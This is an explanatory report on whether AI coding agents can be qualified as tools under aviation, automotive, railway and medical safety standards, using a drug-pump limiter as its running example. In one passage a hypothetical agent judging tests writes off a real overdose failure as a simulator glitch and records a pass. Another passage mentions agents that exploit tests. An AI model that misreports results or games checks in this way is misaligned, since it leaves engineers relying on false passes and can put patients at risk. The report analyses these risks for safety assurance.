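NASA published the simulated qualification documents to help applicants and certification authorities. The documents illustrate what the work involves, but because they are simulated, they cannot show whether an authority would grant credit on a real aircraft.

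In a parallel study for NASA, Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa simulated the qualification of another model checker, Kind 2. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools* (Tinelli, 2015) names several difficulties, including that such tools are complex, and so prone to error themselves, and that they often depend on third-party formal tools. An applicant qualifying the whole model checker has to account for all of these difficulties.

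*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explored a way to avoid qualifying the model checker. The model checker would write out a proof certificate, a record of the reasoning behind its result, and an independent program would check it. The applicant would qualify this certificate checker instead. A faulty model checker could still waste the engineers' time by producing certificates that fail the check, but a working certificate checker would stop them from relying on the model checker's mistakes.

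### Tool confidence in cars and industrial systems

The car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers tools in clause 11 of Part 8. A team first assesses the tool's impact. The impact is TI2 if a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part of the car or fail to detect one there, and TI1 if it could not. Most tools are TI2, according to an article in Semiconductor Engineering. The team then assesses tool error detection, which is its confidence that the project will prevent or catch the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 means medium, and TD3 covers everything else, including cases that nobody has analysed. The two assessments determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

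| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 means that the project needs little confidence in the tool, either because a malfunction could do no harm or because something else would detect it. It is not a measure of the tool's quality. Only TCL2 and TCL3 tools need qualification.

A claim of TD1 can therefore save a company a lot of work, and the Semiconductor Engineering article argues that it needs strong support, such as a redundant tool or a laborious review of the results. The article objects to vendors who justify TD1 by checking one of their own products with another, since code that compiles cleanly with one vendor's tools sometimes shows problems with another's. The article is partly meant to promote a competing vendor's qualification kits, but the objection is fair and resembles DO-330's concern that one error could affect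 both a tool and its checker.

ISO 26262 offers four methods of qualification:

- increased confidence from use, based on a record of earlier use;
- evaluation of the process by which the developer made the tool;
- validation, which means testing the tool against its requirements;
- development of the tool according to a safety standard.

The choice depends on the TCL and on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard, and recommends the other two methods less strongly. At ASIL A and B the preference is reversed. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* specifies that a good history counts as evidence only if the earlier use had the same purpose, in comparable use cases and similar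 conditions.

*LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) shows what the assessment involves in practice. Urribarri, a safety engineer at Woven by Toyota, starts by recording a tool's uses, inputs, outputs, configuration options, version and known faults. For each use, engineers then ask what could go wrong, how it would affect the car, and whether another step, such as a manual check, would catch it. LLVM, an open-source framework for building compilers, is hard to qualify because it is large, highly configurable and always changing. Many vendors have qualified their own LLVM-based compilers privately, so companies repeatedly pay for much of the same work.

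IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, divides tools more simply, into three classes. Class T1 covers tools whose output cannot contribute to the executable program, such as a text editor that generates no code. A T2 tool, such as one that measures test coverage, can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable program. Projects must assess how much they rely on T2 and T3 tools, and they also need evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification.

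### One agent in three uses

Neither the aviation nor the automotive standard covers a hospital pump. But suppose the same coding agent, running the same model, works on a limiter like the pump's for both a Level A system in an aircraft and a safety-related system in a car.

In the first use, the agent writes the limiter and people carry out all the required verification. The agent can insert errors, but the answer to the FAA's question about unverified output is no, so the aircraft project does not have to qualify the agent. For the car, the agent's impact is TI2. If the verification justifies high confidence that the team would catch the agent's errors, the agent is rated TD1 and therefore TCL1, so it needs no qualification there either.

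This result depends on what people check. At Level A, somebody has to compare the code with its detailed requirements and the coding standard, test it under normal and abnormal conditions, and measure which parts the tests exercised. A colleague who skims the pull request and approves it has done only a small part of this. If the company skips the rest because the agent usually writes good code, the agent comes under Criterion 1 and needs TQL-1. In the car, the same shortcut could move the agent from TCL1 to TCL3.

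In the second use, an engineer writes the limiter, and the agent writes tests that nobody reviews. The agent can miss an error in the limiter, by leaving out the case of a power cut or by expecting the wrong result, but it cannot insert one because the tests do not run on the aircraft. If the company claims credit only for the tests, the agent falls under Criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If the company also cancels the code review because the tests pass, Criterion 2 applies and the level rises to TQL-4. In the car, the agent is TI2. Unless another step would expose bad tests, it is also TD3, which makes it a TCL3 tool.

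In the third use, people write both the limiter and the tests, and the agent judges the results. Suppose the limiter has delivered 9 ml and a test requests 2 ml more. The motor turns, which is a failure, but the agent attributes the movement to a simulator glitch and records a pass. An engineer who investigates only the failures the agent reports will catch its false alarms but miss this mistake. The agent's verdicts therefore count as unverified, and the classification is the same as for the unreviewed tests. If a conventional program compares every result with the expected value and an engineer resolves each disagreement between the program and the agent, the project no longer relies on the agent's verdicts and does not have to qualify the agent.

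| Use of the agent | Aircraft, Level A | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code; people do all the required verification | No qualification | TI2 and TD1: TCL1, no qualification |
| Writes code; people skip some of the verification | Criterion 1: TQL-1 | TI2 and TD3: TCL3 |
| Writes tests nobody reviews | Criterion 3: TQL-5, or Criterion 2: TQL-4 if passing tests justify dropping another activity | TI2 and TD3: TCL3 |
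| Judges test results nobody rechecks | Criterion 3: TQL-5, or Criterion 2: TQL-4 if its verdicts justify dropping another activity | TI2 and TD3: TCL3 |

The same agent can require anything from no qualification to the most demanding level, depending on how it is used. A vendor therefore cannot sell an agent that is "qualified" for every purpose, and a company cannot classify one until it has decided which human checks to keep. The table shows only the level each use requires, not whether an agent can meet it. Even TQL-5 may be hard for a language model to meet, because the model's answers can vary between runs.

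In many AI-driven pipelines, one agent does all three jobs, and its use for one job can affect whether it needs qualification for another. The agent that wrote the code needed no qualification because people fully verified the code, which included testing it. If the agent also writes the tests and nobody reviews them, that exemption no longer holds. The company could restore the human review. It could also try to qualify the agent as a test writer, but it would then have to show that a single error could not affect both the code and the tests. For example, an agent that read 0.01 ml per motor step in an outdated data sheet would use that figure in both.

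## Can a language model be qualified as a tool?

A company that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it can support the tool's qualification with four kinds of evidence: complete operational requirements, records of a controlled development process, validation tests, and a history of successful use. The standard and the qualification level determine which combination is needed. A compiler vendor can usually supply some evidence of each kind, but all four are hard to produce for a general-purpose coding agent. In the talk *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, Seres (2025) judged qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs" (large language models), in one line and without a detailed argument. Seres's company, Astra Labs, offers a product for managing AI-assisted work on aerospace projects.

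### Writing the operational requirements

An engineer who tests a C compiler can look up what correct output is, because the language definition specifies what every valid program means. Two engineers can therefore resolve a disagreement about a compiled program without asking what anyone intended.

A coding agent has no such definition. Its input is an instruction in ordinary language, together with whatever source code and documents it reads. Suppose the pump company wants to qualify an agent as a test writer and drafts this operational requirement: "The agent shall write tests that fail if the limiter violates its specification." The instruction is sensible, but no finite set of tests can catch every possible violation, so the agent cannot meet it. The company could instead require something it can check, such as "The agent shall write at least one test for each requirement, and every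 test shall compile." An agent can meet that requirement with worthless tests. Seres gives an example in which a test calls a temperature-conversion function and compares the result with an expected answer obtained by calling the same function again. The test compiles and exercises the right code, but it will almost never fail.

Engineers therefore cannot state exactly the properties the company wants to rely on. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of verifying AI systems. The report deals mainly with AI inside safety functions, such as a vision system that stops a machine, but its scope includes AI that helps design those functions.

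DO-330 also covers how the tool responds to abnormal conditions. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a vendor's qualification kit may include a list of the tool's error messages. A compiler stops at an undefined name and prints a message from that list, but an agent working from an outdated data sheet may write a limiter with the wrong motor step and print nothing unusual.

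### Varying output

People often object to qualifying language models as tools because the same request can produce different answers. This difficulty is real, but engineers can do a lot to address it.

A model writes its answer in small pieces. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Always picking the most probable piece removes this source of variation, but smaller ones remain. Computers round their arithmetic, and on a shared server the order of the calculations, and therefore the rounding, can depend on which other requests arrive at the same moment. If two pieces are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can determine which one is picked, and the rest of the answer may then differ. A company can remove most of this remaining variation by running its own copy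 of the model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) on fixed hardware and software. For an agent, the company must also freeze the prompt, the files the agent can read and the programs it can run.

*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a literature review, recommends tools that store each version of a prompt alongside the code it produced and measure how reproducible the code is. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces an April 2026 draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software. The draft similarly suggests keeping local copies of tools that might disappear and recording the versions of any changing models, data sets or outside services a tool relies on.

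These measures make failures easier to investigate and ensure that the evidence concerns one fixed tool, but they do not make the tool's output correct. A pinned agent that reads "any 60 minutes" as a clock hour will do so every time it receives that prompt. It might still write a correct limiter if somebody changes the wording to "any period of one hour", and nobody has documented which changes of wording matter. Even with perfect repeatability, the company would still not know what the agent should have produced.

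Varying output does not rule out statistical testing either. If an agent mishandles the same task in one run out of a hundred, that counts toward its failure rate, provided the trials use the same settings as the real work.

### Tracing requirements into a trained model

At TQL-4 and stricter levels, DO-330 requires evidence from the tool's developer as well as its user. For a conventional coverage tool, the developer can point to the requirement that the tool report every untested branch, the module that implements it, and the tests of that module. An assessor can look for unimplemented requirements and for code that traces to no requirement.

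The developer of a language model may keep excellent records of training data, training software and test scores, but those records do not link a requirement to a part of the model. The railway draft explains that, in machine learning generally, developers do not break requirements down into components, and the structure of the trained software cannot be analysed. Engineers therefore cannot tell how much of it their tests have covered, and they cannot fill the gap by analysing the code. The draft's explanation concerns AI in the software architecture of railway systems, not support tools, but the same weights would be no easier to analyse inside a tool. "Not analysable" is now slightly too strong, since researchers can identify some internal features of language models, but nobody can yet trace a requirement about 60-minute windows to the weights that would satisfy it.

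An agent that needs only TQL-5 avoids this problem because the case for qualifying it is based on its operational requirements and its performance in trials.

### How much a clean run of trials proves

Suppose the company gives the agent n separate jobs, people verify every result by independent means, and they find no bad ones. If the agent's true failure rate is p and the jobs are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for a series of good releases. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

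(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than one time in twenty.

With 2,000 failure-free trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. This result is still consistent with an agent that makes 15 bad changes in every 10,000. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 failure-free trials. If a few trials fail, it needs considerably more.

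| Failures in the trials | 95% upper bound after 2,000 trials | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15% | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.24% | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 0.31% | about 63,000 |

A company that repairs its agent's prompt after a failure has to restart its count from zero, because the repaired agent is a different tool.

If an engineer needs two hours to verify one change properly, 30,000 trials take 60,000 hours, or more than 30 person-years. Automated checking would take much less time. But if the company had an automated check good enough to catch every bad change in the trials, it could run that check on every real change and would not need to qualify the agent.

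The 3/n rule also depends on three conditions that are easy to miss.

- The verification must catch every failure. If it catches only half of the bad changes, 2,000 clean trials support a bound of 0.3% instead of 0.15%.
- The trials must be independent. If the 2,000 jobs are really 200 jobs in ten slightly different wordings, and the agent gets either all ten right or all ten wrong, n is 200 and the bound is 1.5%.
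- The trials must resemble the real work. Suppose only 40 of the 2,000 involve time. For that kind of job, the company has 40 clean trials and an upper bound of about 7%.

The third condition explains why a new kind of task weakens the result. If the next project consists mainly of timers and schedules, the 7% figure applies to most of it, even though the agent has not changed. If the trials included no work on power failures, they provide no upper limit on the failure rate for that work.

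### Past use and model updates

Most public projects that use coding agents have too little in common with a pump limiter to count as comparable use in the confidence-from-use argument that ISO 26262 accepts, even though developers already use these agents on a scale far beyond 30,000. The projects' records are also weak evidence of correctness, because a fault that nobody has noticed looks like a success.

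The company could collect better evidence from its own work. While its engineers still fully verify everything the agent writes, every change counts as a trial if they log each failure. At 50 changes a working day, the company would take about two and a half years to reach 30,000 trials, and by then it would almost certainly want to use a newer model.

A new model has no trial results of its own. It may perform better than the old one on average but worse at an important task, such as keeping a count through a restart. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines earlier verification, because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. An assessor would therefore have good reason to treat a model with changed weights as a new tool under DO-330, even if the product's name stays the same.

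When a compiler is updated, engineers can limit retesting by compiling a large body of code with the old and new versions and examining only the programs whose output differs. The earlier verdict still holds where the output is identical. Two versions of a language model rarely write identical code for the same task, so engineers would have to judge nearly every result again. They would also need new test cases if they had adjusted their prompts until the old ones passed, or if the old ones may have entered the new model's training data.

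The company can avoid updates by keeping a frozen copy of the weights on its own computers, but this also preserves the model's faults. Some developers publish their weights, which makes keeping a copy practical, but the strongest models are available only through their owners' services, and the owners decide when to retire a version.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

The 3/n rule does not use what the company knew before the trials began. If the agent does a narrow job and its previous version did that job well, most engineers would expect the new version to be good, and Bayesian statistics can take this prior confidence into account. Bayesian methods usually need a probability for every possible failure rate, however, and no one has a sound basis for stating all of them. In conservative Bayesian inference, the company supplies a single judgement, and the method makes pessimistic assumptions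 about the rest.

Say the company wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Before the trials, its engineers are willing to say only that they have confidence θ in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. The method then assumes the least favourable facts consistent with that statement. If the engineers are right, the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest value they allowed. If they are wrong, the rate is just above 1 in 10,000, which is bad enough to make the claim false but low enough for a long clean run to be fairly likely. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is at least

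θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where g is 0.00001 and b is 0.0001.

| Prior confidence θ | Confidence in the claim after 2,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | about 32,700 |
| 80% | 83% | about 17,300 |
| 90% | 92% | about 8,300 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the number of trials by almost half, or by more than two thirds. After a model update, the old version's trials may help to justify a θ of 80% instead of 50%, but they do not count as trials of the new version. The table also shows that 2,000 clean trials contribute little to a claim this strong, since nearly all of the 83% is still the engineers' original opinion.

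An assessor should therefore ask where θ came from. The engineers cannot base it on the trials, since that would count the same evidence twice, and a vendor's benchmark scores on other kinds of work would be weak support. With θ at 50%, the method requires slightly more trials than the 3/n rule. The Bayesian 95% is a degree of confidence in the claim, which is what a manufacturer needs for an assurance case, whereas the 95% in the 3/n rule only describes how surprising a run with no failures would be if the claim were false.

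### The comparison with human programmers

Nobody qualifies human programmers under DO-330, and few could show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. It can seem unfair to hold an AI agent to these standards when it may already write better code than human programmers do.

The objection is right about authorship. Standards do not require a failure rate for a programmer, because other people review and test the programmer's work, and the same already applies to a coding agent. But the comparison does not support a company that wants to drop the review and testing, since an aircraft manufacturer would keep reviewing an engineer's Level A code even if the engineer's last 2,000 changes were good.

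Twenty agents running the same model are also much more likely than twenty programmers to share a misreading. Checks that work well against scattered human errors may therefore work less well against agents' errors, even if the agents make fewer in total.

The FAA also rejects the analogy, at least in the language it recommends. In its roadmap for AI safety assurance, it advises people to "treat AI as a tool, not a human" and to assign responsibility clearly. The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation, but the advice suits a development pipeline, where someone at the company has to answer for the release whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

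### Narrow, frozen uses

The difficulties so far mostly come from asking one agent to do almost anything. Seres recommends training a separate model for each specific use and verifying it against that use. This could make qualification realistic for some jobs.

A language model could link the pump's many tests to its 120 numbered requirements. Each test has a short description, such as "second dose refused after nine", and the model must give the number of the requirement that the test addresses, or answer "none". A wrong link could hide an untested requirement. The model can therefore miss an error but cannot insert one into the pump, which makes it a Criterion 3 tool at TQL-5 in aviation terms.

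Engineers can write operational requirements for this job because the input has a fixed form and there are only 121 possible answers. They can also keep the weights unchanged on their own computer. Above all, they can judge a result quickly. If each link takes two minutes to check, 2,000 trials take about 67 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours, compared with 60,000 hours for the coding agent. A pump company may not have 30,000 real test descriptions, but it might not need that many. A bound of 15 wrong links in 10,000 could be good enough if a separate measurement of test coverage would reveal many of the wrong ones.

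An authority would still have to accept an operational requirement that allows a certain error rate. Conventional tools have defects too, but their requirements do not usually permit a percentage of wrong answers. The company would also need a rule for handling descriptions on which its own engineers disagree, perhaps one that sends every such description to a person.

The easier a task is to specify, the more likely it is that a small conventional program can do it. For example, finding every requirement that states a quantity without a unit hardly needs a language model. Finding every requirement that a reader could misunderstand would be much more valuable, but engineers would disagree about the correct answers. The best candidates for a language model are tasks like linking tests, where people agree on the answers but would struggle to write down the rules.

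*Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) sorts engineering uses of language models by how autonomous the model is, how much its output matters, and how observable that output is. The linking model does well on all three criteria because it takes no action, works behind other checks, and gives answers that a person can inspect quickly. An agent that changes both code and tests overnight and reports success the next morning does badly on all three.

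### What aviation authorities accept

The clearest recent statement comes from a paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur in September 2026. It proposes a risk-based filter for AI tools that approved organisations use. If somebody fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

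This explicitly applies the logic of DO-330 to AI, with no exemption for a good model or a long record. Its practical effect will depend mostly on the words "fully" and "independently". A reviewer who samples one change in ten has not fully verified the output, and a check that the agent can switch off is hardly independent. In car software, *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose rule checks developers can also run themselves, separately from code generation, because "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check." The EASA paper describes the agency's approach and is not a regulation.

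EASA's more detailed documents are still drafts. It published Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and highly automated operations to the earlier guidance. EASA's first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, appeared in November 2025. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with generative AI to follow. An applicant with a coding agent can therefore use the filter as a guide to EASA's thinking, but EASA has no finished rules for generative AI.

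The FAA's roadmap says to work within existing aviation safety requirements, which for software tools means DO-178C and DO-330. The agency has also restricted its own use of generative AI. Its *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* applies to employees and contractors, and AIN's *FAA Sets Interim AI Policy* (2025) reports that agency personnel may not cite generative AI as direct evidence or authority for a decision. This restriction does not bind manufacturers, but it means that an FAA engineer could not justify an approval by saying that a chatbot had found the applicant's tests adequate.

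The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE are also preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Workshop slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, gave the standard's planned publication date as the end of 2026.

### Cars, railways and general industry

TR 5469 acknowledges that mature safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it in safety-related systems. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation and will set requirements. Part 1's scope, as listed in *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, includes the use of AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", which is what a coding agent does. ELISA's slides also mention an Appendix C on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may become the first general answer to when a model counts as a qualified tool, but it is still a draft, and a company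 cannot yet claim conformity with it. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which gives examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a car industry document on AI safety. It covers AI that performs a function in the vehicle or acts as a safety mechanism there, and its clause on software tools applies to the tools engineers use to build such AI models. If a coding agent writes a conventional braking program, the finished car contains no AI, and the ordinary tool rules of ISO 26262 apply to the agent. TÜV Rheinland now offers audits against ISO/PAS 8800, but a certificate for an AI-based vehicle system would not cover the agent that wrote the rest of the car's code.

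For railways, the draft amendment to EN 50716 would add a note that AI techniques can occur in all three tool classes, T1 to T3. It would also clarify that the standard's table of software architecture techniques, which includes an entry on AI, does not apply directly to support tools. It would add no new technical requirements. If the amendment passes, a railway company will be able to use an AI tool on the same terms as any other tool in its class.

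### Medical devices

The guidance most relevant to the pump company is the US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which is final but not binding. It replaced a version from September 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software*, manufacturers can apply the framework in that earlier version to AI tools that they use in production or in the quality system.

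The FDA guidance takes a risk-based approach, so a manufacturer can spend less effort on software whose failure would do little harm. It covers the manufacturer's own systems, such as software that runs an assembly line or tracks complaints. It might also cover an agent that manages the pump company's test records. But the limiter the agent writes is part of the device, so the manufacturer needs separate evidence for it.

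In a 2026 warning letter, the FDA faulted Purolea Cosmetics Lab for using AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequate oversight by its quality staff (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*). AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, which quotes the letter, adds that the company had shipped drugs without validating its manufacturing process and said it did not know this was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The letter enforces rules for drug production, which differ from those for device software. However, the FDA treated the missing review as the violation, and the company could not pass its responsibility on to the agent.

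### Tools with certificates

Public examples of a qualified language model are hard to find, and recent announcements mostly concern conventional programs. Qt Group's *A path towards audit readiness* reports that the German certification body TÜV has certified Coco, a tool that measures test coverage, for the highest integrity levels in several industries, including the most critical class of medical software. Altia (2026) obtained an ISO 26262 certificate for its Safety Monitor, covering systems up to ASIL B, and did not present the product as AI.

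Vendors of safety-critical tools are nevertheless adding language models to their products. eeNews Europe's *VectorCAST 2026 adds AI-driven test creation for safety-critical software* describes a feature that generates unit tests from requirements. A certificate for a tool's established functions may not cover such a new feature, since qualification depends on the version and the use. A company may have qualified a language model for a single project without publishing the work, since applicants have no duty to do so. Until the company or an authority releases the evidence, other manufacturers have no precedent to follow, and their safest course is to verify the generated tests as they would any other unqualified output.

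## Can a model's own tests verify its code?

When the agent that wrote a program also chooses the test inputs and works out the expected results, its tests can mislead in two ways without any attempt to cheat. They can repeat a mistake the agent made when it interpreted the requirement, or they can leave out situations the agent did not consider. (The next chapter deals with agents that exploit tests deliberately.)

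### The oracle problem

*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes the oracle problem as the difficulty of deciding what a test should assert. Some failures, such as a crash in the limiter, need no such decision because they are faults under any specification. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this case an "implicit oracle" and contrast it with the general oracle, the true expected behaviour, which is often ill-defined and only partly knowable. A pump that delivers 10 ml too much does not crash, so a test can catch the overdose only if the test's author knew how much the pump should deliver.

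Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, separate two things that a test has to do. A test t triggers a fault f if the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's output on the same input. It detects the fault only if the output also differs from the test's expected result:

detected(f, t) ⇔ triggered(f, t) ∧ output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)

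A test detects every fault it triggers if its expected result is right, but if that result is wrong, the program can misbehave during the test and still pass.

### When code and tests share a misreading

Suppose the agent takes "any 60 minutes" in the pump's 10 ml requirement to mean a clock hour. It writes a limiter that resets its count at 10:00, 11:00 and so on, and then writes tests based on the same interpretation.

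| Already delivered | New request | Expected result | Limiter's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 ml between 10:00 and 10:30 | 2 ml at 10:40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 ml between 10:00 and 10:30 | 1 ml at 10:50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10 ml at 10:59 | 10 ml at 11:01 | Deliver | Deliver |

Every test passes, yet a patient can receive 20 ml in two minutes. The third test triggers the fault but cannot detect it, because the agent worked out the expected result from its own misreading. If an engineer later corrects the limiter, that test will fail even though the code is correct, and an agent instructed to fix failing tests might put the fault back.

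Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, recorded real cases of this kind. They gave agents built on six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures bend, stretch and vibrate. The agents could run and revise their code before submitting it. Of 926 completed submissions, 249 (27%) failed an independent evaluation. In 71 of these, the program and the agent's expected results shared an error or an unchecked assumption. The model Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same misinterpretation to calculate its expected results, so its program passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks. The count of 71 is approximate because the three language models that classified the failures agreed completely on only 104 of the 249. A fourth model settled the rest.

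An agent can also take a wrong expected result from faulty code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, show this with a routine that should report whether two pieces of text have the same content. The faulty version returned "no" whenever the two texts were stored in different formats. A model wrote a test that required "no" when it saw the faulty version and one that required "yes" when it saw the corrected version.

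Hamidi and colleagues measured how often model-written tests detect faults in model-written code. They collected 73,785 faulty Python programs from five models, discarded the faults that almost any test would reveal, and kept the hardest one for each task and model, 6,066 in all. Model-written test suites triggered 32% to 39% of these faults on average, depending on the test selection method, but detected only 1% to 2%. These detection rates do not apply to faults in general, because the sample contains only difficult faults and some came from task descriptions that were deliberately vague or incomplete. But the gap shows that the tests often triggered a fault and then accepted the result.

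One remedy is to hide the code and have the model work out the expected results from the task description. When Hamidi and colleagues tried this, fault detection in one group of test suites rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. However, they supplied inputs they already knew would trigger the faults, which a real tester could not do. Hiding the code removes one source of wrong expected results, but the model can still misunderstand the description.

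### How much a pass is worth

An invented example shows why the cause of the faults matters. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 programs and 100 are wrong. Half of the wrong programs come from misreading the requirement, and the agent's own tests never catch these because they are based on the same misreading. The other half come from slips, such as a missing line, and the agent's tests catch 90% of those. Independent tests, written by somebody who read the requirement separately, catch 90% of both kinds of fault. Suppose also that every correct program passes.

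| | The agent's own tests | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 900 | 900 |
| Misreadings that pass | 50 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Slips that pass | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Wrong programs among all that pass | 55 of 955, or 5.8% | 10 of 910, or 1.1% |

Before testing, 10% of the programs were wrong. Among programs that passed the agent's own tests, 5.8% were wrong, compared with 1.1% among those that passed the independent tests. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure of how well evidence separates a claim from its opposite, the agent's own tests score 0.29 and the independent tests score 0.82.

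Writing more tests from the same interpretation hardly helps. If the agent's tests caught every slip, 50 of the 950 passing programs (5.3%) would still be wrong. Independent tests that caught only half the faults of each kind would give the same result.

The agent's tests may also become less informative as its coding improves. Suppose a newer model makes coding slips in only 5 of every 1,000 programs but still misreads the requirement in 50. Then 5.5% of its programs are wrong before testing, compared with 5.1% of those that pass, so passing the tests barely lowers the chance of an error. The independent tests lose their advantage over the agent's tests if the second reader makes the same mistake, which is quite possible with a phrase like "any 60 minutes".

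### What the builder leaves out

Now suppose the agent understands the requirement correctly. Its limiter uses a moving 60-minute window and keeps the count through a power cut, but none of its tests involves a power cut. The program is correct, so releasing it would do no harm. A month later, another agent reorganises the memory code and the count no longer survives a restart, but all the old tests still pass.

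Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined what models tend to omit from tests. Four models, each with four styles of prompt, generated 14,320 tests for 895 complex Java functions. Where an input could be true or false, the tests covered the possibilities more than 93% of the time on average. Where the other kinds of input applied, the tests covered empty inputs in 38.8% of cases, missing ("null") inputs in 34.8%, and negative inputs in 23.8%. The tests scored only 0.1 out of 1 for error-handling code. Shi and colleagues point out that human testers also concentrate on normal inputs. In a pump, the neglected cases would include a missing clock reading and a motor that reports an error.

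The most common weakness, found in 73.1% of the 249 faulty engineering programs, was that the agent left relevant conditions out of its checks. One agent checked a three-dimensional simulation only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the programs, often the same ones, the agent relied on checks too general to establish that the numbers were right. An equivalent check for the limiter would be that the delivered total is never negative, which nearly every wrong limiter would pass.

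*VerifierBench* (2026) uses the term "confirmatory self-testing" for a related habit. Agents wrote programs to check other people's solutions, and 16 of these programs contained conditions that the task did not justify. In eight of the 16, the agent had tried its program only on solutions that already met the unjustified condition, so more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

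Skill at programming does not guarantee skill at testing either. Hamdi and colleagues also had 15 models write programs and tests separately, without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct programs, at 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. For GPT-6 Astra, 82.4% of programs were correct and 82.6% of tests met that standard.

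### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April set out to measure what an agent's own tests miss and whether a separate verifier would find it. They start with the difference between what people want and what the software does in use, which they divide into four gaps.

| Gap | What may differ | Example from the pump | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The requirement and the specification | The specification counts steps by clock hour | A person approves what the verifier must demonstrate |
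| Conformance | The specification and the program | The limiter loses its count in a power cut | Independent testing and analysis |
| Evaluation | The tests visible to the builder and the full specification | The limiter passes the visible tests but fails on requests they omit | The verifier keeps its tests hidden from the builder |
| Model | The assumed world and the real one | A motor step delivers 0.012 ml instead of 0.01 ml | Engineers revise the assumptions using data from pumps in service |

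Testing against the specification can close only the conformance gap.

The proposed process uses one agent to build the program and another to verify it. The verifier first writes tests from the specification, without seeing the program, and freezes them. It then reads the program and adds tests aimed at weak points in the code. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the behaviour the verifier observed and the guarantee it violates, but never the test itself. The verifier is not allowed to repair the program, and a person makes the release decision.

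The experiment used three small Python services, each with ten written requirements. Sion and April wrote the first, which handles documents and payments. Two outside models, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, wrote a room-booking service and an equipment-loan service. Each service came with a reference program, a few visible tests and a larger hidden set. The three services had 46 seeded faults between them. Each fault was a small edit that made a reference program fail the hidden tests while still passing the visible ones. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote its own program and tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. Verifiers then wrote more tests in a fresh context, without the builder's conversation. Sion and April ran the procedure five times per service and counted the seeded faults that each set of tests detected.

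| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | False oracles among the tests |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
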